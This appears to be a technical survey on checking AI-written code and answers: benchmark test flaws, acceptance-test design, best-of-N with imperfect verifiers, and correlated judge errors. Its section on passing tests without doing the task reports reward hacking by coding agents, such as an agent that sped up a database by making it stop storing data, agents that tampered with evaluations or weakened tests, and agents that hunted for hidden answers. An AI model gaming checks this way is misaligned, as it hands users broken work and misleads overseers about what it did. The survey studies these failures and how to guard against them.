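Hypothesis, a Python library, generates lists of numbers from 0 to 3 and runs the test on each. When a list fails, it looks for a simpler one that also fails, and here it would report the empty list. A function that always returns 0 satisfies the property, so the user still needs the eight examples.

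A differential test runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares their results. The user could write a slow version that examines every stretch of the list and check that both functions return the same results. This would also catch the fault, unless the slow version contained the same mistake. When a model changes existing software, the old version can be the second implementation wherever the behaviour should stay the same.

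Random inputs can miss rare faults. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that if a fraction *ε* of inputs triggers a fault, the probability that *k* independent random tests all miss it is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For a fault that affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests miss it about 90 percent of the time, and getting that below 5 percent takes roughly 30,000 tests. The fraction also depends on how the inputs are generated. If the generator never produces an empty list, no number of tests will expose the fault in `longest_run`.

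### Testing a program while the model is writing it

Tests can check parts of a program before the rest exists. The property test above can run as soon as the model has written `longest_run`. If a finished part calls an unfinished one, the test can replace the unfinished part with a stub that returns fixed values. Regression tests, which check that existing features still work, can run after every edit.

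A test may fail halfway through only because the model hasn't written the relevant code yet, so a protocol should treat a failed test on an unfinished part as "unknown", much as *interwhen* does with a half-finished solution. Parts that pass their own tests may still not work together. If another function sorted the list before calling `longest_run`, separate runs of the same number would merge, and the program would give wrong answers even if `longest_run` were correct.

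Tests that the model can see help during development but are a weaker basis for accepting code, because the model can keep revising until they pass. Benchmarks therefore use hidden tests for the final verdict. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each SWE-bench task has tests that fail on the original code and pass once someone fixes the issue, along with regression tests. The model sees only the issue and the original code.

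### Wrong code that passes

The first version of Rajan's audit, from June 2026, reported that 28.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept an incorrect patch. Rajan later corrected this to 22.4 percent. The stronger attacker's rate fell from 57.8 percent to 32.0 percent when the attacker could not see any of the reference fix. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 77 percent for the same benchmark.

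These figures are shares of tasks for which someone found at least one wrong patch that passes the tests. Someone deciding whether to accept a patch needs to know the share of passing patches that are wrong, and estimates of that also vary widely.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests by having a model write tests that cover code the originals didn't reach and tests that catch deliberately faulty patches. In one Django task, the original tests used only passwords that were already strings, so 25 patches passed even though they left out a conversion that the issue required. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) took the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed the original tests and had a model write new tests for each one. A new test counted only if the reference fix passed it and the patch failed it. The pass rate on all 500 tasks fell from 85.0 to 58.2 percent.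 This 26.8-point drop is a share of all tasks, though the paper describes it as a share of the passing patches. Of the 425 patches that passed the original tests, 31.5 percent failed the new ones.

The table also includes TestJack, a system that Rajan cites, and Rajan's own check of patches from the leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark.

| Source | Passing patches or runs | Later judged wrong | Basis for the judgement |
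|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | 19.8% | Failed a strengthened test suite |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 | 31.5% | Failed a new test that the reference fix passes |
| TestJack | 4,487 | 34.4% | Failed a new test that the reference fix passes |
| Rajan | 1,344 | 0.9% | Differed on a stated requirement, and model reviewers confirmed the error |

Much of the spread probably comes from how studies define a wrong patch, since a patch can differ from the reference and still be acceptable. Of Rajan's 1,344 patches, 542 (40 percent) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement in the instructions. Two model reviewers both called 47 of them wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12, or 0.9 percent of all the patches. That figure is a lower bound, and no person labelled the cases. On the same benchmark, TestJack rejected 43.5 percent of passing runs, although it used different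 models and runs.

Amrollahi and colleagues started with six known bugs from SymPy, scikit-learn and Astropy, three widely used Python libraries. For each bug, they wrote a Lean specification that the fixed code satisfies and the buggy code violates. The libraries' test suites had accepted the buggy code in all six cases.

One SymPy function should produce the derangements of a list, which are the rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The buggy version compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. This made no difference for [0, 1], which is already sorted, but for [1, 0] the function accepted [1, 0], in which nothing has moved. This one example violates the specification, so it proves the code wrong.

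These cases are weaker evidence against testing than they appear. The researchers chose the six for clarity from about twenty attempts, and they wrote the specifications after the bugs were known. A test written with the same hindsight would also have caught the bugs, and SWE-bench's hidden tests do fail on the buggy code. The derangement specification's advantage is that it covers every list, so its author doesn't have to think of unsorted ones. A property-based test of the same rule would very likely have found the bug too, since most random lists are unsorted. A function that accepted no rearrangements would also satisfy this specification, just as the sorting function that returned an empty list satisfied its own.

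### Correct code that fails

Tests can also require details that nobody told the model about. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any problem they found. OpenAI concluded that 59.4 percent of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

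- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and enforced one way of writing the solution. In one task they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct solution with a different name failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for features outside the description. One task described a single SymPy issue, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
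- The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems.

OpenAI audited only 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and chose ones that a model often failed, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the 500. OpenAI didn't check the 362 tasks outside the audit for flaws.

OpenAI considered the 82 flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or person. If no model could pass them, the maximum score would be about 84 percent. But Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a score of 97 percent for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026. That leaves 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the flawed tasks. Memorization probably explains some of these passes. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, and a model that remembers the fix also knows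 the unstated names. Newer models may also be better at guessing those names. In either case, passing such a test is partly evidence that the model knows what the test's author had in mind.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because the tests accept incomplete work. Engineers chose accepting incomplete work as the main problem for 9.4 percent of all tasks in the benchmark, while AI agents chose it for 4.1 percent, so an automatic audit may understate how often tests miss wrong code.

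Disagreements between tests and arguments can help find such flaws. Elasky and colleagues ran debates between models on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming problems, and the transcripts revealed cases where a problem's description and its tests did not match. They audited these mismatches and built a corrected version, BCB+. If a description asks for a list of distinct words but the test expects them in alphabetical order, code that returns them unsorted will fail the test, even though a critic checking it against the description will find nothing wrong. The critic's argument gives a reviewer a specific sentence to compare with the test, which a bare "fail" does not. Elasky and colleagues don't propose replacing tests with judges, since judges can also be wrong.

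A model can also search for these flaws directly. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a model to flag tasks whose tests check for more than the description specifies. The top 30 public submissions solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others. The gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty. This is consistent with the flagged tests rejecting correct work, but the model may have picked up on something else that makes those tasks hard.

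Making tests stricter can create the same problem. *SWE-ABS* inspected its new tests, found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the reference fix, and revised or removed them. It calls this a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches that the tests would reject.

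An audit of a test suite therefore needs both correct and incorrect programs. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) supplies 82,579 patches for this purpose. According to Rajan, only 9.21 percent of the model-written test suites in that study both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. However, the benchmarks' official tests determine which patches count as correct, so a new suite would be penalized for catching an error those tests miss.

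### Passing the tests without doing the task

Sometimes a model produces code that passes the tests but doesn't attempt what the user wanted. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recounts an example from a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a key-value store, a simple kind of database, about six times faster by having it stop storing data. The modified program still passed its tests. The values in the benchmark were predictable, so the program could give the right answers without saving anything.

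Stoica and his colleagues distinguish two gaps behind such failures. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they write down. In this case, nobody had written that the database must store whatever values users supply. The model gap (here "model" means a model of the environment) is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use. Real users of the database store values that no program could predict.

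Closing one gap can leave the other open. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this database, but not one that lost its data whenever the computer restarted. A written requirement to keep data after a restart would not expose that fault either unless a test restarted the computer.

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and its measured rate depends heavily on the setting. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 frontier models worked on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the evaluation. The rate ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. In *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark in which agents add their own tests, two model judges looked for empty patches, weakened tests and tests that could never fail. They found such cases in at most 1.5 percent of runs for five of the seven agents.

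The rates are much higher when an agent repeatedly revises its code to raise a score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gave agents one set of evaluations and withheld another. It counted reward hacking in 73.8 percent of optimisations on KernelBench, where the task is to speed up programs for graphics processors, and 46.8 percent on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithms. This measure is also broader, because it compares the score the agent could see with the one it couldn't. It can therefore include code that fit the visible cases too closely without any attempt to evade the task.

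Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested models on unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. A low rate of such attempts on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones, where users are also least able to judge the code themselves.

### Setting up an acceptance test

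**The model should not have access to the acceptance tests.** The safest arrangement is to copy the submitted code into a clean environment the model has never had access to, then add and run the tests there. The protocol should use the results of that run, not the agent's own report that the tests passed. Gui's results suggest that a model may look for the tests even when there is nothing to find. Rajan cites an experiment on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which an isolated environment and repeated repairs to the tests together lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking the tests from 69.9 to 12.1 percent. Isolation alone may achieve less.

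**Tests are more reliable when someone other than the code's author writes them.** A model that misreads a request can make the same mistake in the code and in the tests. Ma and colleagues found something similar with formal specifications. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specification before fixing an issue, it solved between 83.8 and 85.6 percent of tasks, about the same as the 85.0 percent it solved without one. With a correct specification from the researchers, it solved between 94.0 and 96.2 percent, though part of that gain came from learning which code to change. Only 56 percent of the model's own specifications passed an audit, and the most common fault was leaving out part of the required behaviour.

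This evidence is indirect because it concerns specifications, not tests. A second model may also share the first one's misunderstanding, especially if both work from the same incomplete request. A person who knows the software's purpose is a better choice for the most important tests.

Tests written by a model need checking too. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9 percent of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches also failed on the correct fix, for reasons such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documentation. A model judge rated 7 of 8 tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. Benchmark developers can catch bad tests by running them on the reference fix. In ordinary use, a team has no reference fix, but it can run tests of unchanged behaviour on the old version of the software. For new behaviour, someone has to compare each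 failing test with the request before rejecting the code.

**It helps to add tests after the model submits its code.** The model can't have fitted its code to tests that didn't exist, and the test writer can look for weaknesses in that particular program. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a procedure in which two families of models look for errors in patches that have already passed, without seeing the reference fix or the tests. An input on which a patch gives the wrong result becomes a new test if the reference fix and every patch not labelled as wrong pass it. This produced 493 tests for 143 tasks. Rajan similarly obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public set of training data.

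If the protocol returns a test failure to the model and allows another attempt, the model can fit its next version to that test, so the revised code also needs new tests.

Teams should record which requirements have no test. One way to find them is to delete part of a working program and check whether any test fails. *Veritas* (2026) did this with the reference fixes for 106 DeepSWE tasks, removing one block of changes at a time. On 36 tasks, at least one incomplete fix still passed all the official tests, which were the strongest the paper examined. The method needs no separate reference solution, so a team can use it on code a model has just submitted. Someone has to review each deletion that passes, because some remove only comments or code that did nothing useful.

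Deleting code can't reveal a requirement that the model never implemented, so the record also has to start from the request and the team's usual standards. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) gave agents constraints taken from real code reviews along with each task. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34 percent) broke those constraints.

The record should also cover assumptions in the tests. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that benchmark publishers should list the hidden requirements that their tests assume. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* went further and revised tasks so that the instructions and tests agreed. An automatic audit had flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and after the revisions about 700 passed it. But when Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the released version, the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch.

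For `longest_run`, the record might look like this before anyone adds the property test:

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the length of the longest run | The request | Eight examples |
| Returns 0 for an empty list | The request | None |
| Leaves the input list unchanged | The team's coding standards | None |
| Handles a million items in under a second | Expected use | None |

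The second row would have pointed the user directly to the fault. For the last two rows, the user can write a test, read the code, or accept the function knowing that nobody has checked those rows.

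## Choosing among several answers with an imperfect verifier

Tests and other verifiers accept some wrong answers. Many systems generate dozens of answers and use a verifier to choose one. This can raise accuracy greatly, because a model that usually fails a task may still succeed on one attempt in twenty. But generating more answers also produces more wrong ones that the verifier might accept.

In resampling, or rejection sampling, the system generates answers until the verifier accepts one or the budget runs out. In best-of-*N*, it generates a fixed number of answers and returns the one the verifier scores highest. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) traces best-of-*N* back to 2005. Resampling returns no answer if none passes, while best-of-*N* always returns one unless the designer adds a minimum score.

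*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that resampling is the more accurate of the two procedures for the same amount of computation, but that both reach the same accuracy with unlimited computation. It also proves that you generally can't predict results with many samples from results with a few.

### How often an accepted answer is right

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability *p* on each attempt. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability *pt*, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of accepted answers that are right is

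*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If a verifier accepts every right answer (*t* = 1) and one in ten wrong answers (*f* = 0.1), the share of accepted answers that are right depends on how often the model solves the problem. At a solve rate of 30 percent, the share is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or 81 percent. At 5 percent, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or 34 percent. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but on the harder problem it receives far more wrong answers for every right one.

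Making more attempts at a given problem doesn't raise this share, because *p*, *t* and *f* are the same for each attempt. The table shows the results for the harder problem.

| Attempts allowed | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| 10 | 27.3% | 51.8% | 20.9% |
| No limit | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0% |

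Extra attempts turn abstentions into answers, but about two in three of those answers are wrong.

The formula is easier to use with odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are *p* to 1 − *p*, and acceptance multiplies them by *t*/*f*. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects measured rates for verifiers of mathematical answers. One language model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds by only 2.5. A trained scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of right ones, which gives a factor of about 30. On a problem that the generator solves 5 percent of the time, 12 percent of the answers accepted by the language model would be right, compared with 62 percent for the scoring model. The generator would need about 20 attempts on average to produce an answer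 that the scoring model accepts, compared with about 3 for the language model. The scoring model's advantage may be smaller in practice, because researchers measured its errors on artificially corrupted answers.

Applying the formula to a model's average accuracy overestimates the result, because problems differ in difficulty. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested best-of-32 with a small model that answered 20.9 percent of school maths problems correctly. A perfect verifier raised this to 77.2 percent. When the researchers flipped 10 percent of the verdicts at random, accuracy fell to 53.1 percent, although the formula predicts 70 percent if every problem is equally hard. On 23 percent of the problems, none of the 32 answers was right, so the verifier could only choose among wrong ones. With 30 percent of verdicts flipped, accuracy was 28.7 percent, lower than the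 45.5 percent achieved by taking the most common answer without a verifier.

### Why a few attempts can be better than many

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances limit the accuracy of resampling, regardless of the number of attempts. They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks, using the original tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the oracle. For each model, they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

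Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger test suites more often. As a result, some weak models' accepted answers were right less often than GPT-4o's first answer, even when the weak models had unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong accepted answer loses *c* points, and abstaining earns nothing. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if the share of accepted answers that are right is above *c* / (1 + *c*). When *c* is 4, that share must be above 80 percent. At this penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though they did not penalize computation. Across the penalties they tried, the best number was often under ten, and it was zero when the penalty was high enough.

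Limiting the number of attempts makes sense because a problem's difficulty isn't known in advance, and each rejection is evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose each attempt has a 30 percent chance of being right on half of the problems and a 5 percent chance on the other half, and the verifier again has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.1. An answer that passes on the first attempt is right 68 percent of the time, but one that first passes on the tenth attempt is right only 41 percent of the time. A protocol should therefore record how many attempts an answer took.

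The best number of attempts varied between models. For Code Llama it was much higher when the penalty for wrong answers was small, and the researchers found no clear reason for this. HumanEval is also ambiguous about some unusual inputs, so a few of the programs marked wrong may be acceptable. The "under ten" result applies only to these tests and models.

### Adding a second verifier

Requiring a second verifier with the same error rates to accept the answer as well can improve on 34 percent. If the two verifiers' errors are independent, a wrong answer passes both 1 percent of the time, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0095), or 84 percent. The share is 65 percent if their verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.2, 49 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and still 34 percent if both accept exactly the same wrong answers.

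Language models that act as judges tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave judges pairs of responses in which the better one was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, each chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21. They were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges by the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation.

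*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even smaller benefit from a panel of nine judges, which was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Adding independent judges can help, even if they are weaker. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier judges raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 percent, so the panel with the most independent evidence isn't always the most accurate.

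### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model whose answers it checks. It is then most likely to accept the kinds of wrong answer that the model tends to produce.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A judge that works out its own answer and accepts whatever matches will accept the errors it shares with the model it is judging.

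*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect directly with 37 open-weight models as both solvers and judges. It measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's unaided accuracy. In the example with *p* = 0.3, the gain is 81 − 30 = 51 percentage points. Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in another model family. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. The models tested had at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over exactly to current frontier systems.

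Having a judge solve a few tasks itself can reveal mistakes it shares with the answers it will check. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a frontier model praised a bug in code that handles touching time intervals. When asked to write the code itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts, and its own answers contained variants of the same misunderstanding. A smaller model succeeded all three times and wasn't fooled by the bug. Testing the frontier judge this way cost about 15 pence. The study covers only a few tasks, but it gives a good reason to run this test on a sample of tasks before trusting a judge's verdicts on them.

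The shared mistake can also come from the user's request. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added one misleading sentence to programming problems while leaving the hidden tests unchanged. A model generated 64 programs for each problem, and the system chose among them using tests written from the same misleading description. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, accuracy of the chosen programs fell from 85.8 to 72.0 percent. For 84.0 percent of the problems, at least one of the 64 programs was still correct, but the tests often failed to identify it. The misleading sentence also made the model write fewer tests that could have exposed the error. Removing the sentence from the test writer's instructions alone reduced the number of wrong choices.

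### Dividing a compute budget

A fixed budget can buy more attempts, attempts from a different model, or more checking. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, presents a method called SPLIT for choosing among these. For one model and *N* attempts on a given problem, the probability of returning a right answer is

[*pt* / *s*] × [1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>], with *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

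Here *s* is the probability that a single attempt passes. The left factor is the acceptance formula, and the right factor is the probability that at least one attempt passes.

SPLIT also accounts for differences in difficulty, for models that fail on the same problems, and for judges that repeat their mistakes when asked again. It estimates these from a pilot, a set of tasks with known answers and typically 8 to 64 attempts at each. It then predicts the success rate for each way of spending the budget and picks the best.

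These corrections can be large. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27 percent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96 percent of them. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in a second model, Gemma-7B, would add 5 percentage points if the two models failed independently, but it adds only 1.6.

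Iyengar tested SPLIT on published data from seven benchmarks, 26 models and 175 software agents, covering mathematics, science questions, programming and software repair. SPLIT used half of the tasks as a pilot and planned for the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each approach lost compared with the best plan in hindsight, averaged over several budgets. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

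| Approach | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, public tests | MATH-500, model judges | GPQA, model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.94 | Not tested | Not tested |
| One judge call per answer | Not tested | Not tested | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | Not tested | Not tested | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Always using the strongest model worked badly on MATH because small budgets didn't allow even one attempt. One answer from the 70-billion-parameter model uses about as much of the budget as eight from the 8-billion-parameter model. With a budget equal to four small-model answers, the strongest-model rule produced no answers, while SPLIT generated three answers with the small model and solved 36 percent of the problems.

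Taking a majority vote over more judge calls improves the accepted answers only if it raises *t*/*f*, which a team can measure in its pilot. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, but it raised the acceptance of wrong answers proportionally more, from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, so *t*/*f* fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote accepts such answers more often than one judge does. On GPQA, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right answers by 7 percent. This added between 1.2 and 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts.

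A strict verifier can also lower the solve rate when the system makes few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, submitting one patch without a check solved 32.5 percent of the issues. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 from a model judge lowered this to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt. SPLIT used no check for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This comparison counts an abstention as a failure, so a team that would rather have no patch than a wrong one might still want the strict check.

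Iyengar also recommends stopping as soon as an answer passes and using the rest of that task's budget on unsolved tasks. In simulations based on the CodeContests data, stopping early used 5 to 25 percent less of the budget with about the same success rate. Moving the unused budget to other tasks raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average.

Iyengar's data also show that a verifier's error rate can vary widely with the generator. The share of wrong programs that passed was higher for stronger models. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which was higher for weaker models.

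A strong model's errors can be harder to catch than a weak model's, yet a smaller share of its passing programs can be wrong because it makes far fewer errors. Suppose the weak model is right 10 percent of the time and the strong one 85 percent, and the tests accept every right program. With Iyengar's rates, 12 percent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5 percent of the strong model's.

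SPLIT needs tasks with known answers that resemble the real work, and its predictions failed when a small pilot contained only older, weaker systems. It is better at ranking plans than at forecasting their success rates. In several tests, fitting a simple curve to the pilot results gave forecasts that were at least as good.

### Getting finer scores from a language model

Best-of-*N* works poorly when the verifier gives several answers the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces such ties by using the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible score before it writes one. It averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, while an ordinary judge reports only the most probable score.

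Suppose a model rates two patches from 1 to 5. For patch A, it gives a probability of 70 percent to a score of 5 and 30 percent to a score of 4. For patch B, the probabilities are 55 and 45 percent. An ordinary judge gives both patches a 5. Weighting the scores by their probabilities gives averages of 4.70 and 4.55, so patch A ranks higher.

The full system scores each answer several times on a 20-point scale and averages the results. For coding tasks, it also gives separate scores for whether the work meets the requirements, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs show errors. To save computation, it compares each answer with a few leading candidates instead of with every other answer.

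On Terminal-Bench V2, an ordinary judge gave tied scores to 26.7 percent of pairs, while the weighted scores produced no ties. With weighted scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the successful attempt higher in 74.7 percent of pairs after one evaluation and 77.5 percent after sixteen. Combining the three criteria gave 78.3 percent, leaving a selection error of about 0.22.

Breaking ties can mean choosing the wrong answer, as one pair of attempts to speed up a database query shows. In 100 runs, the ordinary judge preferred the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With weighted scores on the 20-point scale, the verifier preferred the successful attempt 77 times and the failed one 23 times. The selection error fell from 0.44 to 0.23. But the ordinary judge never preferred the failed attempt, so a protocol that sends ties to a person might do better with the coarser scores.

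The table shows what the finer scores gained when the system chose among several attempts.

| Benchmark | Average single attempt | Chosen by LLM-as-a-Verifier | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three attempts | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The verifier achieved 38 percent of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25 percent on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench attempts came from three models, and the best scored 76.8 percent alone, so choosing among all three added only 1.4 percentage points over always using that model. The Terminal-Bench result is more encouraging, because choosing with Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on the average attempt of GPT-5.5, a stronger model.

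Averaging repeated scores reduces random variation but doesn't remove mistakes that the judge makes every time. The system also returns its top-ranked answer even when every answer is wrong. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) instead uses separate agents to propose, run and audit checks of specific claims. It produces evidence for its verdict rather than a single score, and it can abstain.

### More samples, a better verifier or a better model

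A team can choose between more samples, a better verifier and a better model by running a pilot on tasks with known answers and sorting the failures. If the system often returns nothing, but the answers it accepts are right often enough for the intended use, more samples will help. If the samples often include a right answer but the system returns a wrong one, the team needs a better verifier, preferably one that doesn't share the model's mistakes. If the samples rarely include a right answer, the team needs a better model. In that case, a better verifier would mostly replace wrong answers with abstentions, which may still be worthwhile when errors are serious.

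The less often the model is right, the better the verifier must be. Suppose a user needs 95 percent of accepted answers to be right, or odds of 19 to 1. If the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, its answers start with odds of 1 to 19, so *t*/*f* must be at least 361. Even a verifier that accepts every right answer could then accept at most one in 361 wrong answers. If a better model solves the same problem 30 percent of the time, the limit is about one in 44. The team should measure *f* again for the new model, because its wrong answers may be harder to detect.

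Comparing a stronger model's first attempts with the current system's accepted answers is also useful. If the first attempts are right more often, drawing more samples from the current model and checking them with the same verifier can't close the gap.

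## Checking reasoning steps written in ordinary language

Models do much of their reasoning in ordinary prose, which programs can't check directly as they can a move in a maze or a proof written in Lean. A reader can judge a step such as "The tenant gave notice in March, so the lease ended in June", but no parser can reliably turn it into data. A protocol can either use a trained step verifier, which estimates how likely each step is to be right, or have a language model translate the steps into logic and let a solver decide whether each one follows. Both methods rely on a model that can make mistakes, and neither helps to judge an answer that doesn't depend on the written steps.

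### Scoring a trace

A step verifier reads the problem and the steps so far and estimates the probability that the latest step is right if the earlier ones are. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li et al., 2026) multiplies these estimates to score the whole trace, so a trace with step scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60 gets about 0.56. If the estimates are accurate, this product is the probability that every step is right.

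Some systems use the lowest step score instead, which is 0.60 in this example. Thirty steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.55, about the same as the short trace with one doubtful step, but their lowest score is 0.98. The product suits protocols that depend on whether the whole trace is right, while the lowest score is less sensitive to how finely a model divides its reasoning.

### Where the training labels come from

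Training a step verifier requires many steps labelled right or wrong, and the most direct way to get them is to ask people. PRM800K, the most widely used human-labelled dataset, has about 800,000 labels but covers only 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). People also disagree about steps. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that 30 percent of the annotated solutions for ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a maths solution, were discarded because agreement was too low.

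A cheaper method labels a step by sampling continuations. A model finishes the solution several times from that step, and the label is the share of attempts that reach the known right answer. If 7 out of 10 do, the label is 0.7. This measures how often the model succeeds from that step, not whether the step is valid. In the race puzzle, the invalid line "David did not finish last, so he finished second" would get a high label because David did finish second. A valid step in a very hard problem could get a label near zero because the model fails later.

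Formal tools avoid this confusion. Kamoi and colleagues had small models solve problems in formal notation, then labelled each step with the solver Z3 or the proof assistant Isabelle. Suppose the premises are "*A* implies *B*", "*B* implies *C*" and "*A*", and a model derives *C* in two steps:

1. From *A* and "*A* implies *B*", it derives *B*.
2. From *B* and "*A* implies *B*", it derives *C*.

For each step, the solver looks for a case in which everything the step cites is true but its conclusion is false. It finds none for the first step, so that step is right. It finds one for the second step, with *B* true and *C* false, so that step is wrong. The model should have cited "*B* implies *C*". The conclusion still follows from the original premises, so the model reached a right answer through a wrong step.

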